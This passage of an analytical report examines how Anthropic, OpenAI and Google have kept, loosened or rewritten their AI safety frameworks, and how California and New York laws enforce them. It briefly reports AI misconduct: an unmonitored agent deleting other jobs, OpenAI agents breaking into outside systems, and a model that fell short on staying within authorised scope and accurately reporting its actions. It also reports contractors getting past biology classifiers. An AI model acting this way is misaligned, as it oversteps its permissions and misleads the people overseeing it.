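Smaller failures came earlier. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had not used basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

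The three-day delay hardly matters, but it is easy to establish because the promise set a date. The weak testing is more serious, since a model that performs below its ability in tests is easier to clear, and an outsider would have found it much harder to detect. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the promise, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. That may well have improved the tests, and it also made the next deadline easier to meet.

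Some safeguards were still unfinished when a threshold was reached. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its models had met its automated-research threshold. Its policy lists protections that it plans to complete before that point, including logging all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the logs for problems. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company's routine monitoring still did not cover some employees and some work on highly sensitive computing clusters. An unmonitored agent there had deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was still some way from completing the list. Because the policy describes these protections as plans, failing to complete them in time would not clearly breach it.

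Developers have also published model documentation late or not at all. Google and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a summary of the model and its tests, saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

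Neither explanation is absurd. GPT-4.1 was less capable than some models OpenAI had already documented. But customers could use an "experimental" Gemini as freely as a finished one, and any danger would have been the same. The promise relied on the vague word "significant" and set no deadline, so each company could decide that its report wasn't due yet. This is a serious weakness in a safety framework, because outsiders often have no other way to learn whether a model reached a threshold. If the report comes out three weeks after the launch, their criticism comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

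### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to repair important software before attackers could use similar tools against it.

The Responsible Scaling Policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, according to ai.rud.is, so Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy. Earlier that month, Anthropic had added a sentence confirming that it could pause development or take similar steps even when the policy did not require it to.

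Anthropic later made this choice a more regular arrangement. It limited the successor model, Mythos 5, to invited users and sold the public Fable 5, which had the same weights and broader filters. This looks much like an if-then commitment, since a safeguard against a dangerous ability had to be ready before general release. But Anthropic had not written a threshold beforehand, so it alone decided when the restriction began and what would be enough to end it.

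There are reasons not to read too much into this case. Restricting the model brought Anthropic publicity and goodwill, and the company could still work with large customers. The ai.rud.is commentator also thinks equally capable models are already freely available, which would reduce the benefit of holding this one back. Still, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its framework did not require it to.

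Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview was also breached. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it, and said that nobody had taken the model's weights or reached customer data. A restriction can fail in this way whether a rule requires it or executives choose it.

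### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer test of whether a company will give up revenue for its standards. The model was due in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it was expected to power both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its headline.

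The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised it to do and whether it reported its actions accurately. These evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, so its results don't show whether it has reached any capability threshold.

OpenAI's standard seems to have been partly a comparison with the previous model. This is useful because staff can agree that a new model shouldn't be more deceptive than the old one without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable in general. But if the old model was already bad, matching it is little evidence that the new one is acceptable.

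OpenAI's sacrifice was real but limited, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks later. It also had its own reasons to be careful, because its agents had broken into other organizations' systems that summer. Customers who give an agent access to their files are likely to care whether it exceeds its instructions or misreports what it did. Far fewer of them would be bothered by a model that is better at explaining virology to a terrorist. Commercial pressure may therefore have favored safety more in this case than it would for biological weapons.

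Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same objection applies to Mythos Preview. In both cases the public benefited from a good decision it could not have required. A new chief executive, or the same one under more financial pressure, could see similar results and launch.

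Mowshowitz's theory, which explains much of this behaviour, is that leading developers take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture but technically stays below it, he expects the company to act as though the model had crossed it. Claude Opus 4 fits the second prediction, because Anthropic applied the safeguards although the model scored below the company's own figure. Mythos Preview fits it more loosely. In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, while writing that its arguments "likely still support" the previous rating.

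In each of these cases, the people who made the decisions were stricter than the written rule required. This reflects well on them, but it is weaker evidence that thresholds work. If companies treat a threshold as a guide to what they already care about, it will constrain them least when they stop caring. Mowshowitz would like companies to sometimes honour a threshold even when they think the result is silly and complying does them some real harm. None of the cases above is a clear example of that.

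### Scores for promises kept

Individual cases can mislead because companies publicize their good decisions. The broadest attempt to check a whole set of promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can do. Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded each company on its public disclosures.

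| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest-scoring company | 83% |
| Average of all sixteen companies | 53% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies with 0% for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights because they disclosed nothing, but they may have protected them all the same, since security teams dislike describing their defences. The figures imply that the other five companies averaged about 54 percent on this commitment, almost the same as the overall average, so the low score is mostly due to nondisclosure. But the companies made this promise to the public as well as the government, and the public can't rely much on a promise that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet each commitment.

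Some companies now publish their own accounts of how they are meeting their commitments. Anthropic (2026) maintains a page on its voluntary commitments, which it last updated in July. Such accounts make a company easier to grade, but the company chooses what goes into them. The filters were off for most of a year while Anthropic was publishing detailed descriptions of its safeguards, and a study based on public disclosures would have given it full credit for those safeguards.

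The Seoul commitments allow a simpler check, because the signatories promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and whether a framework exists is about as clear a question as AI governance offers. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of companies with published frameworks included only ten of the sixteen original signatories.

These results don't show that companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones. Nobody has made that comparison, and a fair one would be difficult because vague promises, such as Google's on unfair bias, are hard to break. A simple count of known breaches would therefore make specific promises look worse.

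Companies seem to have been most reliable when a promise was tied to an event they controlled and wanted, such as a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI had their biology safeguards running on the day they released the models that needed them. Companies were less reliable at keeping promises to do something continuously in the background, such as running a filter on every route to a model. Outsiders are least able to check promises of this kind, however exact the wording.

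## How have companies rewritten their thresholds and the duties attached to them?

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten theirs. The companies made a few thresholds harder to reach, but they more often changed what they had to do once a model reached one. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic announced that change and defended it at length. Some smaller changes were harder to notice, and Anthropic left at least one important change out of its list of amendments.

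### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's first rewrite, in October 2024, replaced several numbers with general descriptions. The 2023 policy had called for a testing safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale, and for testers to use 1 percent of compute to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it couldn't yet predict how large a margin it needed. Under the new text, testers had to match the effort expected of a likely attacker and estimate informally how further progress would change the results.

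The rewrite also weakened the duties attached to one threshold. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had described was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, and it now had to argue that each model was far enough below every threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from the same month, quotes Anthropic's description of the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced".

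Anthropic left AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) undefined in its 2023 policy but promised to define it by the time it developed models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Without that definition, Anthropic would have had no further point at which it had to stop once its ASL-3 safeguards were in place. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger cited this promise, answering that there was "a commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

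Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the research threshold into two levels. Anthropic had so far described some of the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but it no longer had to specify the tests for them in advance.

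A reader could easily have missed that version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy replaced an older promise with a promise to reconsider its thresholds. On its policy web page, Anthropic calls the changes in this version "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the old one. Only the changelog mentions both.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 launch, and changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, which the footnote defined as people without access to the systems that process the model's weights.

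Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. That is a reasonable argument about probability, but a single thief who published the weights could give everyone an unprotected model. The change also looked convenient because Anthropic was about to say that it met the standard. Anthropic did publish a redline, a copy of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked.

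### How the competitor clause grew

Anthropic's competitor clause became much broader in the October 2024 rewrite. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, compares the two versions. The 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, loosening the restrictions made sense only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

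The two clauses cover very different situations. Suppose a rival with ordinary commercial motives is about to release a model that can coach novices in making a pathogen. The model's filters are weaker than Anthropic's, and nobody expects a catastrophe that month. The first clause wouldn't apply, but the second probably would.

Anthropic's changelog describes eleven of the "most notable changes" in the 2024 rewrite, including the deletion of the sixfold margin and the 1 percent figure but not the wider competitor clause. With so few examples this may be chance, but it fits the idea that people notice a missing number more easily than a reworded exception.

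OpenAI added a competitor clause of its own in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two companies that both followed this last condition couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but both could still drop to just above the level of a third company that had no such rule.

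Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser condition. Google says its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations in the field adopt similar ones. Google can invoke this condition even if no rival has released something dangerous, and it doesn't have to announce publicly that it has done so.

### Dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if its rivals don't.

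Anthropic moved protection against theft by states into the recommendations. RAND, an American research institute, calls this Security Level 4. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed something similar before it developed models beyond the next thresholds. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, so the change affected only future models. But a pause was most likely for those models, because Anthropic had no quick way to reach that level of security.

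Anthropic also merged its two thresholds for AI research. The lower one covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration in progress. The merged threshold kept the higher level, which removed the lower one. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

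If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It no longer has to make that case, but the Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 must discuss those risks whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The new policy therefore requires less of Anthropic for a model above the old threshold, but it may require more for a model just below it, because Anthropic has to publish the analysis anyway.

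Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and stopped mentioning cyber operations. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

In place of the old competitor clause, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

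| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
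| There is strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic used to start from a high standard and need a reason to lower it, but now it starts from a lower standard and needs evidence about its rivals before it has to do more. The second commitment is especially hard to trigger because it requires evidence about every relevant rival, so a single secretive company would prevent it from applying. If Anthropic were 90 percent confident in each of four rivals, and its errors about them were independent, it would be only about 66 percent confident in all four (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

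The first commitment may already have come close to applying. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and in November 2026 it declared that threshold met on the basis of future models. But the commitment also requires a clear lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that month that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). While that remains true, Anthropic can fairly say that it has no clear lead. Neither of the promises to delay is likely to apply in a close race, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

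### Four small updates

Anthropic updated the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified the automated-research threshold, which had referred to a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers had noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress and said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

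The median employee in Anthropic's February survey thought that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. If the threshold had referred to productivity rather than progress, the company would have had good evidence that the model had already crossed it. Anthropic may always have intended the stricter meaning, and doubling productivity is much less alarming than doubling progress. But someone who had read the original wording as referring to productivity would have seen the change as raising the threshold.

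Version 3.4, in July, tightened one duty and loosened two. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted part of a public Risk Report, though it was already doing so. It no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. The report may also describe Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed analysis. The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days.

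The table classifies the main changes. "Looser" means Anthropic has to do less in at least some circumstances, even if the change was sensible.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Sixfold margin and 1 percent rule replaced by general requirements | Looser |
| 2.0 | Self-copying models prompt more tests instead of safeguards | Looser |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | Stricter |
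| 2.0 | Competitor clause covers more situations | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Looser |
| 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped | Looser |
| 3.0 | Protection against state theft becomes a recommendation | Looser |
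| 3.0 | Lower research threshold removed | Looser |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals added | Stricter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Double" refers to progress, not productivity | Clarifying, but looser on one reading |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new types of weapon reworded | Unclear from Anthropic's summary |
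| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees have to see unredacted reports | Looser |
| 3.4 | Redactions must be disclosed | Stricter, but already the practice |

Since version 3.0, most of the stricter changes have concerned what Anthropic must publish and who may review it, while the looser ones have mainly affected when it must hold back a model or how well it must protect one. This pattern fits the prediction that companies relax thresholds as their models approach them. The dates alone prove little, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any amendment will fall close to a launch. The content of the changes is stronger evidence, since the insider exclusion narrowed a standard Anthropic was about to apply and the merger removed a threshold it could barely rule out.

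### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the case for if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He defends the new version partly by citing a collective action problem: the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if the most careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful may take the lead. He also argues that by stopping, Anthropic would lose influence over the industry and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

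Karnofsky also thinks the old policy put Anthropic staff under pressure to wrongly find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could mean pausing for years. A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly because its conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company. But this removes the pressure partly by removing the finding's consequences, so a company could candidly report a high risk and then carry on.

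Some of the promised safeguards may also have been impossible to provide. RAND says that no one can currently achieve Security Level 5, its highest level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to protect Anthropic's weights from the strongest state attackers in the time available without a long pause or a comparable sacrifice. By contrast, he credited the ASL-3 requirements with getting many departments to work together on the biology filters. He concluded that a company responds best to targets that are ambitious but achievable.

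That idea led to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company, by its own judgement, met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic keeps the original wording and target date in an archive, so readers can check whether it made the goal easier. The Roadmap of 19 October added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

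Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. This is evidence that published commitments create some resistance inside a company, since there would have been little reason to spend a year removing empty ones. The timing also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wrote version 3.0 to accommodate Opus 4.6, because the project began long before that model was ready.

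### The critics' reply

Few critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old policy regardless of the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should be held accountable for making promises it couldn't keep. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't secure its systems against hackers working for states.

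Outsiders can't easily check private conversations, but Hubinger's comments were public. He had written that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and accused the person who doubted this of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. The policy had always allowed amendments, but a reader who had been criticized for doubting the pause was unlikely to conclude that Anthropic might delete it.

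Other critics distinguished between revising a policy and removing its purpose. People who accepted that the RSP was a "living document" expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more. Many had seen the promise to pause as the policy's purpose, and some had relied on it when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. Mowshowitz compares this with an earlier belief, which he had shared, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic may never have formally promised that, but he says the company knew many people believed it and did little to correct them.

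Since 2023, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards, and Williams and Freund note that all of its commitments were therefore conditional in principle. They also blame Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but it became more positive as they studied the policy. A company in Anthropic's position could keep the promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and then use its competitor clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the competitor clause would have a reason to play down how much risk it was adding.

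They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They would also have liked more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before releasing highly capable models. These would be a small burden compared with a pause, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

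Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a promise nobody will keep isn't worth much. But he and the critics disagree about what the old promise achieved before anyone had to keep it. Williams and Freund point out that breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny, and that a pause would have been a credible warning. Karnofsky expects that a pause in the current political climate would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. The policy's text can't settle this, since Anthropic never reached the point of pausing under it.

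### A delay that the policy didn't require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, even though it had dropped its pause commitment nine months earlier. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

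Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company might still pause after removing its duty to do so. It is weaker evidence than holding back a finished model would have been, because Anthropic kept selling the models it already had. The delay also didn't obviously cost shareholders anything, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

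Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether a six-week pause is enough, though Amodei considers it very substantial. Mowshowitz's view that developers take their thresholds seriously but not literally fits the episode fairly well, because Anthropic acted on the concern behind its old pause commitment after deleting the commitment itself.

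The company also adopted a new rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's period is less than a quarter of the shortest he suggests. The 14 days are easy to count, but Anthropic will decide which models advance the frontier. It describes the rule as an experiment, which makes the rule easy to change.

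### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous ability, including persuasion. OpenAI was worried that models might become persuasive enough to help governments or others manipulate the public. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "High" in any category after safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list.

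OpenAI's models had been getting fairly close to a High rating for persuasion. In its January 2025 report on o3-mini, OpenAI compared its models' arguments with those people had posted on a debating forum. The models ranked between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI rated their persuasion "medium". It described performance above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. A High rating would have been awkward because filters can block questions about viruses but can't easily stop a general-purpose chatbot from writing persuasively.

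OpenAI explained that the new framework covered only abilities that could plausibly cause new, measurable and severe harm that was either immediate or irreversible. The company would deal with persuasion by investigating misuse and through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The distinction is coherent, since manipulation tends to do its damage gradually. But a ban on certain uses applies in the same way no matter how persuasive a model becomes, and OpenAI no longer has a level of persuasive ability that would by itself stop a release.

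Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Within six months of each other, the two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether much the same risk belonged in a safety framework.

OpenAI announced the removal of persuasion, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed a change missing from its list of revisions. The first framework called for testing versions of a model that were further trained for particular tasks. The new one generally required such tests only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights. As with Anthropic's competitor clause, an outsider had to compare the two texts to find the change. OpenAI had begun another rewrite by August 2026, according to Axios.

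### Google's two revisions on one day

Google changed both its AI principles and its safety framework on 4 February 2025. The new Frontier Safety Framework was stricter in several ways than the May 2024 original. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold for the first time and added an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them. It also added the condition about whether other developers adopt similar protocols. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of advanced models inside the company.

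The change to the AI principles attracted far more attention. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The 2025 version of the principles omitted this list.

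In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They didn't mention that Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons. Journalists found out by comparing the old and new pages, and some employees and human rights groups objected. The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but these promises are much more open to interpretation than a refusal to build weapons.

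Google shortened its promise to avoid unfair bias but kept it. The promise had never prevented Google from doing anything specific, so the company had little reason to remove it. The weapons pledge was clear enough to get in the way of some contracts, but it still left room for argument, and Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud computing contract in 2022 while the pledge was in force. This fits the prediction that companies weaken vague commitments by interpreting them and precise ones by rewriting them.

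| Change | How the company disclosed it | Reason it gave | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Published new principles without mentioning the deletion | Global competition, which democracies should lead | Wide news coverage and protests from some staff and human rights groups |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Announced it with the new framework | The risk didn't meet its new criteria | Some news coverage and criticism from researchers |
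| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Changelog and redline | Theft by insiders added little to the risk | Mostly from specialists |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Announcement and a new policy | Rivals might not pause | Wide news coverage and long arguments among specialists |

None of these companies gave the public much time to object. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can comply without giving any advance notice. It keeps old versions online but provides redlines only for version 2.2 and the four updates since version 3.0. Readers have to compare the texts themselves for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which contained most of the largest changes.

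Outsiders could prove that the wording had changed in all four cases. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they could often also connect the change to a model's test results or launch date, because the companies had published those too. They couldn't do this for Google's weapons pledge without knowing which contracts Google had turned down. Even with the best evidence, outsiders learned of a change only after the company had made it, and no critic persuaded any of the three companies to restore what it had removed.

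## Do laws and outside reviewers make thresholds firmer?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write safety frameworks. None of these laws sets the level of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A company therefore runs a legal risk if it breaks its own thresholds, but a much smaller one if it sets them high from the start. Outside reviewers can check a company's measurements, but so far they have worked on terms the companies agreed to.

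### Writing, measuring and enforcing

An outsider can write a threshold, take the measurement or punish a breach, and each of these prevents different kinds of dilution. Suppose a legislature had set the figure for the developer that promised to hold back its model if more than 10 percent of novices succeed in a trial. The developer couldn't have started at 40 percent or changed the number before a launch, but it could still have given the novices only two afternoons with the model. An independent laboratory would have run a fairer trial and had no reason to explain away a result of 12 percent. But the developer could still have ignored both the legislature's figure and the laboratory's result unless somebody could penalize it for doing so.

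A legislature can also enforce a threshold that it didn't write. This is like a traffic law that makes each driver publish a personal speed limit and fines anyone who exceeds their own. A driver who published 40 and drove at 45 would be fined, while one who published 90 could legally drive at 85. The law would do some good, because everyone could see who had published 90. But it would punish the more careful driver, and people would soon publish high numbers.

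California and New York require AI developers to follow their own frameworks rather than meet a limit set by someone else. The EU's approach is somewhere in between.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

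The law quantifies the harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's legal document uses much the same figures. But the law describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material", and leaves developers to decide how likely such an incident has to be and which capabilities would make it likely.

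Developers may also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer could therefore raise a threshold on the day it launched a model and explain why a month later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since a new version must be published by the day it takes effect.

California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must also describe the role of any outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and why.

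A California Legislature analysis lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum summary, adds that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A $1 million fine isn't much money to a leading developer. Suppose, as before, that admitting a model had crossed a threshold would cost a company $200 million in delay. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine, even if the fine were certain. An official finding that it had broken its safety framework might hurt it more, particularly with customers who had relied on the framework.

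Supporters of the bill made major concessions to get it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

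The amendments also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. This looks unfortunate because, when Anthropic's biology filters were off for eleven months, the people using the unfiltered models were contractors. A contractor who noticed that the model answered questions the public version refused would have been well placed to report it. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. That would have helped Dave, the ethics worker who expected to have to blow the whistle, only if the bad launch he feared had risked a catastrophe.

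### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly set an external limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is about as vague as the language in Google's AI principles, but a court would have decided what it meant.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law. Lawmakers responded to Hochul's complaint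 by having each company write the specifics itself.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026) says that large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law.

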